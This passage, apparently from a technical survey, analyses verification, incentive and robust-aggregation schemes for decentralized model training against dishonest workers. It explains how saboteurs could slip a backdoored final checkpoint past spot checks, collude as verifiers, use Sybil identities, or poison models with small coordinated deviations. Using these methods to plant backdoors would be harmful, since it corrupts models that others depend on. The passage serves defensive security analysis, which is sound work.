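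As written, the protocol requires an exact match. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different machines round differently, and propose using high precision and a tolerance too small to allow any "meaningful" attack. This may be hard to achieve at scale. Li and Dahmani (2023) argue in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* that a similar scheme, DLchain, scales poorly to modern graphics cards and large models because it needs nearly identical results.

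### What a reward-seeker earns

Let ρ be the share of stages that the worker trains honestly, Q(ρ) its chance of passing, and M the cost of training every stage. If the worker has no competitors for the task, and fake stages cost nothing, its average payoff is

u(ρ) = Q(ρ)·R − (1 − Q(ρ))·γR − ρM

A worker who fakes d of the T stages passes only if all α checks land on the other T − d stages. The chance of this is

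Q = (T − d)/T × (T − d − 1)/(T − 1) × … (α factors)

which is never more than ρ^α.

Suppose a task pays 100 tokens and requires no deposit, full training costs 60 tokens, and the verifier checks 5 of the 100 stages at random. Honest work earns 40 tokens. A worker who fakes one stage spends 59.4 tokens and has a 95% chance of passing, so it earns 0.95 × 100 − 59.4 = 35.6 tokens on average. Faking ten stages lowers the chance of passing to 58% and the average payoff to 4.4 tokens. A reward-seeker therefore does better by completing the work honestly.

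In this example, even one check would be enough. The chance of passing would equal ρ, so the expected payoff would be 100ρ − 60ρ = 40ρ, which is highest when the worker trains everything. Skipping a stage would save 0.6 tokens but reduce the expected reward by 1 token.

Competition makes cheating more tempting, because a worker who skips stages finishes sooner. Zhao and colleagues assume that several workers may race to complete the same task and that only the first one gets paid. If P(ρ) is the chance that nobody else finishes before a worker who trains a share ρ honestly, the payoff becomes

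u(ρ) = P(ρ)·[Q(ρ) − γ(1 − Q(ρ))]·R − M·∫₀^ρ P(x) dx

The integral accounts for the fact that a worker stops computing when somebody else wins. If P(ρ) = e^(−ρ/2), an honest worker has a 61% chance of winning, and its average payoff falls from 40 to 13.4 tokens. With one check, a worker that fakes a single stage now earns slightly more, 13.5 tokens, but with five checks it earns only 11.1.

Zhao and colleagues proved that, without any deposit, a number of checks proportional to the logarithm of T is enough to make honesty the best choice if competition is not too fierce and the reward is high enough. Their formula gives 11 checks in this example, which is enough but not the minimum. With a deposit about as large as the reward, the number of checks needed doesn't grow with T.

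*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes two other disadvantages of the race. Every worker except the winner wastes its computation, and the worker with the fastest hardware should always win if all are honest, which gives the others a reason to cheat. *SEDULity* instead has workers train different parts of the tasks and gives each some chance of earning a block.

### The verifier's dilemma

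So far we have assumed that the verifier is trustworthy, but in an open network the verifier is also a stranger working for pay. If no worker cheats, a verifier gains nothing by checking. Reynouard and colleagues found this problem among blockchain validators, and Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of the result.

Suppose that verifiers report only "success" or "fail", that checking costs them something, and that honest work always passes. If the worker trains honestly and the verifiers check honestly, every check ends in "success". A verifier who reports "success" without checking receives the same payment and saves the cost of the check, so it gains by changing only its own behaviour. No payment rule can therefore make honesty the best choice for both the worker and the verifiers when everyone else is honest.

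A bonus for catching cheats gives verifiers a reason to check only if enough workers cheat. Checking at least one stage costs M/T, or 0.6 tokens in the example. If a verifier earns 60 tokens more for exposing a cheat than for passing honest work, checking can pay only when at least 1% of workers cheat. The bonus therefore has to grow as the system deters more workers from cheating.

Reynouard and colleagues' trap blocks solved this problem for blockchains, but traps are harder to make for training. A run made almost entirely of fake stages takes little compute to produce, but a verifier would discover it by checking one stage and would have no reason to check the rest. A run with only a few fake stages takes nearly as much compute as a real one.

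Zhao and colleagues therefore hide the traps, which they call flags, inside every honest run. The worker secretly selects a share η of the stages and trains each with one of two alternative seeds, flag 1 or flag 2. These stages use the data in a different order but still train the model properly. The worker publishes a hash of its list of flags so that it can't change the list later.

The verifier first retrains a chosen stage with the normal seed. If the result doesn't match, the verifier tries one of the flag seeds, and if that fails too, it reports the other flag. It earns R₁ for each flag it reports correctly and nothing for a normal stage, and it loses 2R₁ for a wrong report. If there were only one kind of flag, a verifier could report it whenever the normal seed failed, without retraining the stage again. Because there are two, it would have to guess which to report, and it would be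 wrong half the time and lose R₁/2 per guess on average.

An honest verifier retrains every chosen stage once and the flagged ones twice, so its average profit per stage is

ηR₁ − (1 + η)·M/T

Zhao and colleagues print η/2 inside the bracket, but their reward rule leads to η. They set R₁ above (2/η + 1)·M/T, which is 6.6 tokens in the example with 20% of stages flagged. At this reward, an honest verifier makes a profit of 0.6 tokens per stage, while one that reports every stage as normal without checking loses 2.64.

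Five verifiers check the same stages and commit to their reports before seeing one another's. The protocol accepts a report as correct if at least three verifiers agree on it. If each verifier checks five stages, their combined rewards average 33 tokens, on top of the 100 the worker receives.

This vote is open to fraud. The guarantee for verifiers holds only if at most two of them collude. Three could declare every stage invalid, outvote the other two and get an honest worker rejected. Under the published reward table, each would collect 6.6 tokens per stage. Verifiers can join freely until all five places are taken, so one person with three accounts might be able to do this.

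Flags also make it easier for a worker to hide a fake stage, for example by labelling it flag 1. Each verifier tries one of the two flag seeds at random. No seed reproduces the fake stage, so the verifier reports the flag it didn't try, which is flag 1 half the time. At least three of the five verifiers therefore confirm the label with probability 1/2, which lowers the chance of catching a fake stage they check from 1 to 1/2. That chance falls to 5/16 if one verifier colludes with the worker and to 1/8 if two do.

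*VeriLLM* (2025), which describes a system for checking the outputs of finished language models, deals with lazy verifiers differently. Verifiers must commit to values from their own computation before they learn which ones they will have to reveal, and they can't tell checking jobs from ordinary ones. As with flags, they have to report something they can hardly know without doing the work, so the proof about "success" and "fail" reports doesn't apply.

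### Experimental results

Zhao and colleagues tested the version with flags on two small image classifiers, using a single consumer graphics card. Each run had five verifiers and 1,000 stages, 20% of them flagged. The reward was twice the training cost, and there was no deposit.

Workers who submitted a stolen, previously trained or invented model never passed, because every stage of such a run is wrong. Workers who faked only some stages sometimes passed, but with at least ten checks per verifier, they lost money on average unless they trained at least 90% of the stages honestly. With 50 checks, the system caught almost all partial fakes. It would still usually miss a worker who faked only one of the 1,000 stages, since 50 checks have a 5% chance of including that stage.

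Honest training took 2,782 seconds, and each verifier took 171 seconds to check 50 stages. That is 6.1% of the training time, slightly more than 5% because flagged stages need a second pass. Zhao and colleagues report this overhead per verifier, so all five together repeat about 31% of the work.

Each verifier also had to receive 333 megabytes of weights for one model and 658 megabytes for the other. These amounts grow with model size. The weights of a model like Covenant-72B take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so checking 50 stages with two checkpoints each could require sending about 14 terabytes to every verifier.

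### Adding an outside gain

Suppose a saboteur in the first example, with a trusted verifier and no deposit, receives an outside gain G if its fake passes. Faking one stage then earns 35.6 + 0.95G tokens, compared with 40 for honest work, so the saboteur prefers to cheat when G exceeds about 4.6 tokens.

A deposit can reverse this choice if it is large enough. Let q be the chance that the fake passes, s the computing cost it saves and D the deposit. Honest work earns R − M, and cheating earns

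q(R + G) − (1 − q)D − (M − s)

Cheating doesn't pay if this is no greater than R − M, which means that

D ≥ (qG + s)/(1 − q) − R

If a saboteur fakes one stage for an outside gain of 1,000 tokens, q is 0.95 and s is 0.6, so the deposit must be at least 18,912 tokens. With flags, the chance of catching the fake is half as large, and the deposit rises to about 38,900 tokens. If two of the verifiers collude with the saboteur, it rises to about 159,000.

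When a saboteur has a large gain to make and needs to corrupt only one stage, a trusted verifier that checks α of the T stages must require a deposit of about T/α − 1 times the gain to deter them. This is 19 times the gain with 5 checks in 100 stages, and 99 times with 10 checks in 1,000 stages. Deterring reward-seekers takes only a few more checks as a run gets longer, which keeps the overhead low. But if the verifier adds only those few checks, the deposit needed to deter a saboteur grows almost in proportion to the length of the run.

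Honest workers have to lock up the same deposit. In the example, they would lock up 18,912 tokens to earn a profit of 40, and false alarms in slightly more than 0.2% of runs would wipe out that profit. A tight tolerance for rounding differences makes false alarms more likely. More checks would reduce the required deposit, but a verifier would have to repeat half of the training to bring it down to about 900 tokens.

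Designers often omit G, the gain from outside the system, from this calculation. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) calculates the expected loss from a false result by multiplying the deposit by the chance of a challenge. It assumes that everyone maximises expected value and concludes that participants have no rational incentive to cheat. Because the formula leaves out G, this conclusion covers only attackers whose gains come from inside the system.

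The attacker must also actually lose the deposit. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) describes an attacker who challenges their own false result from a second account and gets the money back as the challenger's reward. If the system pays challengers half of every confiscated deposit, this attacker loses only half, so the required deposit doubles.

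### How many stages a saboteur has to fake

The deposit is so large because the saboteur in the example fakes only one stage. If it had to fake more stages to do any damage, the verifier would be more likely to catch it. The following figures are for a trusted verifier that checks 5 of 100 stages.

| Fake stages | Chance of passing | Average payoff without outside gain or deposit | Deposit that deters an outside gain of 1,000 |
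|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 35.6 | 18,912 |
| 10 | 58% | 4.4 | 1,317 |
| 20 | 32% | −16.1 | 387 |

Zhao and colleagues rely on this effect in their answer to the problem of saboteurs. With flags, a worker who fakes d stages passes with probability at most

(1 − d/2T)^α ≤ e^(−αd/2T)

Zhao and colleagues show that if α of T stages are checked, anyone who fakes more than (2T/α)·ln(1/ε) stages passes with probability at most ε (Proposition D.1). For 1,000 stages, 50 checks and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 184 stages. With a trusted verifier it would be 92, because the factor of 2 comes from the fakes that workers disguise as flags. They conclude that a model that passes is effectively correct if faking a small number of stages can't do it much harm.

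That condition is doubtful, because under their definition a worker trains a stage honestly if it computes correctly from the previous checkpoint, even if that checkpoint is fake. One fake stage can therefore replace all the weights. A saboteur could train 999 stages properly and then publish the hash of a different model for the last one. The verifiers choose stages at random, so they have a 95% chance of missing the last stage. If the saboteur labels that stage as a flag, the fake passes 97.5% of the time. The coordinator might notice a useless model when it tests the result, but a copy of the honest model with a backdoor could pass those tests.

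Always checking the last stage would prevent this attack and add little computation. The saboteur would then have to fake an earlier stage and hope the damage survived the honest training that followed. If it faked the second-to-last stage, only one honest stage would follow to undo the damage. The experiments measured detection and earnings, so they don't show how long a backdoor would last.

A saboteur may not need a 99% chance of success. With 50 checks in 1,000 stages, it can fake about 27 stages and still avoid detection half the time. The faked stages could all come near the end of the run, when little training remains to correct them.

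Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting the damage each fake stage can do. Workers would publish a compressed version of every checkpoint that roughly preserves the distances between checkpoints, and verifiers would first check the stages with unexpectedly large changes. This would probably expose a worker who swapped in an unrelated model, but it would be less useful against a backdoor that needed only small changes to the weights. Verifiers would also have to keep some random checks. Otherwise, a saboteur could avoid every check by making fake changes smaller than the honest ones, much as Fang and colleagues' forger did.

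More checks help most against saboteurs who need to fake many stages. If each verifier checked 500 of the 1,000 stages, a saboteur could fake only about 18 stages, down from 184, and still have a 1% chance of passing. But each verifier would then repeat more than half of the training, and a saboteur who needed to fake only one stage would still pass 75% of the time.

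## Paying workers only when their answers agree

A coordinator can do without verifiers by giving the same task to several workers and comparing their answers. If the answers are close together, it accepts them and pays everyone; otherwise it discards them and pays nobody. A dishonest worker who wants the money then has a reason to stay fairly close to the correct answer, even if most of the other workers are dishonest too.

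Akbari Nodehi and colleagues call this the game of coding, after coding theory, which studies how to recover data from partly corrupt copies. With plain repetition, recovery normally requires more correct copies than false ones. The game of coding needs only one honest worker, but it assumes that the attacker wants the coordinator to accept the workers' answers.

### The acceptance rule

In the simplest version, one honest worker and one attacker both report on a correct answer u, which is a single number. The honest worker's report differs from u by a rounding or approximation error between −Δ and Δ, so two honest reports can differ by up to 2Δ. The attacker knows u and can report anything, but can't see the honest worker's error. The coordinator accepts the reports if

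largest report − smallest report ≤ ηΔ

The threshold η is at least 2, so that honest workers always pass. After accepting the reports, the coordinator estimates u as the midpoint between the largest and smallest.

Suppose that u is 100, Δ is 1 and η is 2. If the attacker reports 101, the coordinator always accepts, because the honest report is between 99 and 101. If the attacker reports 102, the coordinator accepts only when the honest report is at least 100, which happens half the time. The coordinator never accepts a report above 103. The attacker can therefore cause larger errors only at a higher risk of rejection.

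Two quantities describe the outcome. The acceptance probability, PA, is the chance that the coordinator accepts the reports. The mean squared error, MSE, is the average squared distance between the estimate and u in accepted rounds. The coordinator's utility must not decrease as PA rises or increase as MSE rises. The attacker's utility must strictly increase with both.

The attacker wants its report to be accepted because a rejected report earns no reward and doesn't affect the result. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues also mention workers who report market prices to a smart contract and can profit from trading at a distorted price. The model can therefore include gains other than the reward, as long as the attacker gets them from a result the coordinator accepts.

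### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is usually part of a public smart contract, so the attacker can read it before choosing a report. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The coordinator works out the attacker's best response to each threshold, then picks the threshold that is best for itself. If the attacker has several equally good responses, the coordinator assumes the attacker will choose the one that hurts the coordinator most. The chosen threshold and the attacker's response to it form the equilibrium.

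If the honest error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ and Δ, the largest MSE that an attacker can cause at a given PA is

MSE = Δ² · [(η + 2)²/4 − 3(η + 2)·PA/2 + 7·PA²/3]

This is a simplified form of the formula that Akbari Nodehi and colleagues derived, and it needs a correction only when η is below 8/3 and PA is high.

In an example from Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, Δ is 1, the coordinator's utility is 25·PA − MSE, and the attacker's is log MSE + ¾ log PA. A naive coordinator sets η to 2, the largest possible difference between honest reports. The attacker responds with a report about 2.26 away from the truth, randomly above or below it, which gives a PA of 0.37 and an MSE of 2.10. At equilibrium, the coordinator raises η to 6.75 and the attacker moves to about 6.14 away from the truth, which raises PA to 0.807 and MSE to 10.07.

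The coordinator now gets an answer more than twice as often, and its utility rises from about 7.1 to 10.1. Its typical error, the square root of the MSE, also grows, from 1.45 to 3.17. The honest worker's report is never off by more than 1, but the coordinator doesn't know which report that is. The result depends on the weight of 25 in the coordinator's utility, and the naive threshold would be better if that weight were below about 18.

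A looser threshold also helps honest workers, who lose their pay whenever the coordinator rejects a round. If a task pays 10 tokens and costs 4 to compute, an honest worker loses 0.3 tokens per round on average when PA is 0.37, and gains about 4.1 when it is 0.807.

The method uses more computation than the spot checks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. With two workers and a PA of 0.807, each accepted answer takes about 2.5 computations.

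Paying for agreement also requires workers to keep their answers secret until everyone has committed to one. An attacker who knows u and can read the honest report before submitting its own can place its report exactly at the edge of the permitted range. At a threshold of 6.75, the attacker's report would pass every time and raise the MSE to about 15.1. Workers should therefore publish a hash of their answers before anyone reveals them.

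### Why extra identities don't increase the error

Suppose the correct answer is 0, the honest worker reports 0, and an attacker reports 6, which is within the permitted range. The midpoint between the lowest and highest reports is 3. If the attacker adds eight more identities that also report 6, the mean rises to 5.4 and the median to 6, but the midpoint is still 3. If one of the attacker's identities reports −0.5 instead, the midpoint moves to 2.75, which is closer to the truth.

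Akbari Nodehi and colleagues proved that this holds generally. In their proof, they replace every hostile report with a copy of the one furthest from the truth, which leaves PA unchanged and never reduces the error. Removing the duplicates then leaves the largest and smallest reports unchanged. An attacker with many identities can therefore achieve no more than an attacker with one, and the equilibrium is the same.

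The proof assumes that at least one honest worker remains in the group, so it doesn't cover an attacker who fills every place. The utilities also don't count how many payments an attacker receives. If the coordinator pays every identity, an attacker with nine identities collects nine rewards, even though the extra identities can't distort the result any further.

Adding honest workers doesn't always help the coordinator. The coordinator usually doesn't know how many there are, so it sets the threshold as if there were only one. If there are more, the attacker adjusts its reports to the actual number. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues found one example in which the coordinator's utility rose with more honest workers and another in which it fell.

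Until 2026, these analyses assumed that the attacker's error didn't depend on the correct answer. Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, proved that any strategy whose error does depend on the answer has the same PA and MSE as one whose error doesn't. But PA and MSE are averages, so an attacker who wants one particular answer to be wrong could save its largest errors for that answer without changing either.

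### VISTA: changing the threshold during training

Training repeats the game thousands of times, and the workers report gradients, which are long lists of numbers. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the analysis to such lists. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) uses the extended version to train models. In each round, the coordinator sends out the current weights and a threshold, and every worker returns a gradient. If all the gradients lie within ηΔ of each other, the coordinator combines them and updates the model. Otherwise, the weights stay the same.

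The best threshold falls as training progresses. At first the true gradient is large compared with the attacker's error, so frequent updates are worth some inaccuracy. Later the gradient shrinks, and the same error can overwhelm it. In a test problem with three weights, training with a fixed threshold of 60 progressed quickly but soon stalled. A threshold of 10 was slower at first but ended with a much smaller error.

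VISTA therefore adjusts the error it tolerates to the size of the gradient:

target MSE = c · ‖g‖²

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and c is a constant. With c = 5, the target is 20 when the gradient has length 2, and 5 when it has length 1. The coordinator chooses the smallest threshold at which it expects the attacker to cause this much error. It must announce the threshold before it receives the new gradient, so it estimates the length from a running average of gradients it accepted earlier. Once the target falls below the error expected at η = 2, the threshold stays at 2 and the learning rate starts to shrink.

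Akbari Nodehi and colleagues proved that, at some point in the first T rounds, the expected squared length of the gradient is no greater than

[2(L₀ − L*) + ℓσ²b²(1 + ln(T + 1))] / [2pb(√(T + 2) − 1)]

L₀ is the initial loss, L* is a value that the loss can't fall below, and ℓ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The initial learning rate is b, the expected error at η = 2 is σ², and p is the lowest acceptance probability. Over a long run, the bound shrinks in proportion to ln T/√T. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe this rate as matching ordinary training with honest workers. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million reduces ln T/√T by a factor of about 6.7. A small gradient means that the loss has levelled off, but it doesn't guarantee a good model.

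The theorem assumes that the coordinator knows the exact length of the current gradient and how the attacker responds to each threshold. It also assumes that the attacker is myopic, meaning it considers only the current round, and that the attacker's errors cancel out on average. A myopic attacker has no reason to favour one direction, but someone planting a backdoor might push the weights the same way in every round. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues leave such attackers to future work.

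Their largest experiment trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. One honest worker and one attacker took part in 5,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 16 times. The threshold started at 41 and could move between 2 and 80. VISTA performed better overall than the fixed thresholds on training loss, but the researchers didn't report accuracy on new images.

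The attacker in these runs was a program that drew its errors from the theoretical best response. The researchers gave log PA a weight of only 0.00001 in the attacker's utility so that it would face a meaningful trade-off between error and acceptance. The experiment therefore tests how well VISTA adjusts the threshold, but provides no evidence that real attackers behave this way. It used only two workers because nobody had yet worked out the equilibrium for gradients from larger groups. A separate test with ten workers, up to nine of them hostile, used a problem with a single weight.

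### Learning how an unknown attacker responds

A coordinator usually doesn't know how much an attacker values acceptance. Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary*, give it a way to find a good threshold by experiment. The coordinator uses each of a series of thresholds for many rounds and estimates PA by counting how often the reports pass. It can't measure the error directly because it doesn't know the correct answers, but it can calculate the MSE from PA with the formula above. The formula works for any attacker that causes as much error as it can at its chosen PA, whatever weight it gives to acceptance. The coordinator then calculates its own utility at each threshold and keeps the threshold with the highest utility.

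The number of rounds needed at each threshold is more than

(8ℓ²/λ²) · ln(2m/δ)

Here, ℓ is the limit on how quickly the coordinator's utility can change with PA, m is the number of thresholds, λ is the acceptable shortfall from the best utility, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. Suppose the coordinator from the earlier example tries 25 thresholds between 2 and 8, and wants a 95% chance of coming within 1 point of the best utility. With ℓ at 40, the guarantee requires about 88,000 rounds per threshold, or 2.2 million in total. This is a worst-case figure, and a faster version of the method drops thresholds once they are clearly worse than the others.

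The coordinator also incurs losses from every bad threshold it tries. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) counts these losses by evaluating the whole learning process, not just the final threshold.

Akbarinodehi and colleagues still assume that the attacker is myopic and always prefers a higher PA, and that the coordinator knows how honest errors are distributed. A patient attacker could deliberately fail at strict thresholds until the coordinator settled on a loose one, then exploit it for the rest of the run. It remains an open problem whether this would work and how to prevent it.

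### An attacker who wants rejection

The equilibrium depends heavily on how much the attacker values acceptance. In the earlier example, the attacker's utility was log MSE + w · log PA, with w equal to 0.75. If the coordinator keeps the threshold at 6.75 but faces attackers with smaller values of w, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on acceptance, w | PA | MSE | Coordinator's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
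| 0.75 | 0.81 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 15.1 | −7.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 18.2 | −16.4 |

For the attacker in the last row, tightening the threshold to 2 would lower PA to about 0.03. The coordinator would need a threshold of around 58 to raise PA to about a half, and the MSE would then be about 860.

Even this attacker never chooses certain rejection, because log PA falls without limit as PA approaches zero. In another example from Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, the attacker's utility is log MSE + ¼ log(PA + 0.3), so certain rejection lowers it by only a limited amount. The coordinator's utility is PA − MSE, which gives acceptance little weight. At equilibrium, the threshold is 2 and PA is zero, even though the attacker's utility still increases with PA, as the theory requires.

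A saboteur that wants to stop the training doesn't meet that requirement. Without computing anything, it can send −100 every round while the honest workers send about 0.2. The reports then differ by about 100, and the coordinator rejects them. If the coordinator loosens the threshold, the saboteur can send −10,000 instead.

VISTA has no defence against this. A rejected round leaves the weights, the running average and the threshold unchanged, so if every round is rejected, the model never moves from its random starting point. The convergence theorem doesn't apply either, because it divides by the lowest acceptance probability, which is zero here. The method for unknown attackers would record no acceptances at any threshold. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues acknowledge that recovery fails when attackers don't value keeping the system running.

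Larger groups make this attack easier. If 5% of the available workers are saboteurs and the coordinator picks workers at random, about 90% of pairs contain no saboteur, compared with about 60% of groups of ten and fewer than 1% of groups of 100. A saboteur who uses extra identities to raise its share of the workers from 5% to 50% leaves only about a quarter of pairs without a saboteur. The game of coding therefore resists Sybil attacks by people who want acceptance, but not by people who want rejection.

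Honest workers may also leave, since with the earlier figures each of them spends 4 tokens per round on computing and receives nothing. Deposits are hard to use here because two conflicting reports don't show which worker lied, and confiscating both deposits would also punish the honest worker.

The median handles a lone saboteur much better than the agreement rule does. If nine workers send 0.2 and one sends −100, the median is 0.2 and training continues. But if six of the ten send −100, the median is −100. Under the agreement rule, the same six workers can stop training but can't get −100 into the model, as long as at least one worker in the group is honest.

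To discard outlying reports safely, the coordinator has to assume that most workers are honest, which is the assumption the game of coding was meant to avoid. If the coordinator kept the agreement rule and discarded the report that differed from the rest, it would stop the lone saboteur. But if nine dishonest workers agreed on a false value, it would discard the only honest report.

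## Filtering out harmful updates

When fines can't deter a saboteur, the coordinator can try to make the saboteur's updates harmless. In data parallelism, it can use robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme values. Unlike the game of coding, robust aggregation works whatever the attacker wants. But it needs a majority of accounts to be honest, so one person with enough false identities can defeat it.

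A single worker who knows the other updates can choose the exact result of an ordinary average, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017).

Suppose seven workers each send an update for one model weight. Five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two saboteurs each send −50. The honest average is 1.04, but the average of all seven is about −13.5, so the weight moves in the wrong direction, 13 times as far as it should. The median of all seven, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0.

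### Rules for combining updates

The coordinate-wise median takes the median for each model weight separately. It works as long as fewer than half of the workers are hostile.

The trimmed mean is a similar method that drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping two at each end of the example leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97. But the coordinator has to guess how many saboteurs there are. If it drops only one value at each end, one −50 remains and the average is −9.2.

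Both rules look at one model weight at a time. *SpectralKrum*, a 2025 paper on a newer filter, *SpectralKrum* (2025), points out that an attacker can therefore deviate slightly on every weight without standing out on any of them. A deviation of 0.01 on each of a million weights adds up to a distance of 10, because distance is the square root of the summed squares. The median's guarantee weakens for the same reason. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) derives an error bound for it that contains the factor

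2 · (1 + B/(n − 2B)) · √d

where B of the n workers are Byzantine and the model has d weights. With two saboteurs among seven workers, the factor is about 3.3 for a single weight and 3,300 for a million. This is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates:

1. The coordinator measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
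2. For each update, it adds up the distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where f is the number of saboteurs it wants to withstand.
3. It applies the update with the lowest total and discards the rest.

In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so each update's score is calculated from its three nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.02, the other honest updates score between 0.03 and 0.09, and each −50 scores about 5,192. Krum outputs 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

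If the score covered all the other updates, two saboteurs could defeat the rule together. One would send −50 and the other −7.47, which would then be the exact average of the seven updates. The average of a set of values has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the coordinator would pick −7.47. Because the score covers only three neighbours, the −50 doesn't help, and −7.47 scores about 213.

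Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of saboteurs and n is the total number of workers, so it allows at most two saboteurs among seven workers or 48 among 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small modification that raises the limit to just under half of the workers.

Krum's original guarantee is that its output points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. The guarantee also requires honest updates to be accurate. With seven workers, two of them saboteurs, the typical error of an honest update must be less than about 14% of the gradient's length. The gradient usually shrinks as training progresses, so this condition becomes harder to meet. Workers can compensate by using more examples per update, but they need four times as many to halve the error.

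Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each one can pull. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result, and compute

v′ = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is a worker's update and τ is the greatest distance from the previous result at which an update counts in full. The rule shortens any longer deviation to τ. If the previous result was 1.0 and τ is 0.5, each hostile update of −50 counts as a deviation of −0.5. The honest deviations add up to 0.2 and the hostile ones to −1, so the new result is 1 − 0.8/7, or about 0.89.

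Karimireddy and colleagues proved that centred clipping works with up to 10% hostile workers. At 10%, the guarantee is loose, allowing an error of up to 20 times the typical distance between honest updates, although they didn't try to find the best constants. They also showed that no rule can guarantee an error below about a third of that distance with 10% hostile workers.

| Rule | Result in the seven-worker example | Hostile workers tolerated among 100 |
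|---|---|---|
| Average | −13.5 | None |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 0.97 | As many as it drops at each end |
| Krum, original version | 1.0 | 48 |
| Centred clipping | 0.89 | 10 in the proof, more in experiments |

These limits apply to the workers who take part in a given round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that saboteurs can exceed the limit in some rounds even when their share of the whole network is safe. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are saboteurs who are always online, while each honest worker is online a fifth of the time. An average round has 16 honest workers and 20 saboteurs. The median's guarantee no longer applies in such a round, though the result may still be usable, depending on what the saboteurs send.

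### Small deviations that add up

An update as extreme as −50 is easy to filter out because no honest worker would send it. But *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that saboteurs can do serious damage with values that honest workers might have sent. Honest gradients vary because each worker computes on different examples. A coordinated group can stay within that range and push the model in the same direction every time.

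Suppose an honest update has a typical random error of 0.1, and the saboteurs shift the combined update by 0.02 per round. A shift that small is hard to notice in a single round. Over 1,000 rounds, the random errors partly cancel and add up to about 3, while the shifts add up to 20.

In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, attackers who controlled 20% of the workers could cut the accuracy of an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs by 50%. The attack evaded all the defences that existed at the time and didn't require knowledge of the other workers' data. The attackers also used the method to plant backdoors without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

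Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule that treats each round separately, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Such a rule gives the same result whether the slightly low values in successive rounds came from the same worker or from different ones. In the worst case, an error remains however long training lasts.

Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

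mₜ = (1 − β) · gₜ + β · mₜ₋₁

With β = 0.99, a worker averages over roughly its last 100 gradients, which reduces a random error of 0.1 to about 0.01. This brings the honest updates closer together, so a saboteur's update must be closer to them to go unnoticed. Averaging doesn't shrink a consistent push in the same way, because pushes in the same direction don't cancel out.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, usually including five attackers. Momentum generally improved all the aggregation rules, and centred clipping gave the best results in almost every test. Against one attack, it came close to the accuracy of training without attackers even when 11 of the 25 workers (44%) were malicious, far above the proven limit of 10%.

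Momentum works as a defence only if workers keep the same identities from round to round. If a different group of workers may be hostile in each round, the lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which a permissionless network can't do reliably.

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes newer attacks whose updates look statistically plausible but still bias the combined result. In *SpectralKrum*'s experiments, a version of Krum called FullKrum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across the attacks tested, lower than simple coordinate-wise medians.

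Such results are hard to turn into a general ranking. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that researchers use different datasets, attacks, measures of success and ways of dividing the data among workers. Krum's poor results in one set of tests are therefore good evidence that it can fail, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in another network.

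### Unusual but honest updates

Robust aggregation can also damage a model when nobody is attacking it. Suppose six of seven workers train on English text and one trains on Welsh. For a model weight that matters only for Welsh, the six might send an update of 0 and the seventh an update of 1. Averaging these gives about 0.14, so the model slowly learns some Welsh. Taking the median gives 0, so the weight never changes if every round looks like this.

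Karimireddy and colleagues produced this effect with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made each digit half as common as the one before and divided the images among 16 honest workers, each of whom used one image per update. The median and related rules reached only 75% accuracy, the score a model gets by learning only the two most common digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean didn't have this limit. The researchers warn that imbalanced datasets and language tasks often produce skewed updates that cause this problem, while image recognition with large batches is usually safer.

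*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) notes that uneven data undermines robust aggregation and helps attackers manipulate the model. When updates from honest workers vary more, a filter has to accept a wider range of updates to avoid rejecting honest ones.

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that the two main families of filter cannot avoid this conflict. The first family, which includes Krum and centred clipping, measures how far an update lies from a reference, such as the average of the other updates or the evaluator's own update. If an honest worker with unusual data sends an update 5 units from the reference, a filter that lets the model learn from it must also let a saboteur deviate by 5 units. A stricter limit would stop the saboteur,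 but it would also prevent the model from learning what the honest worker's update could teach it.

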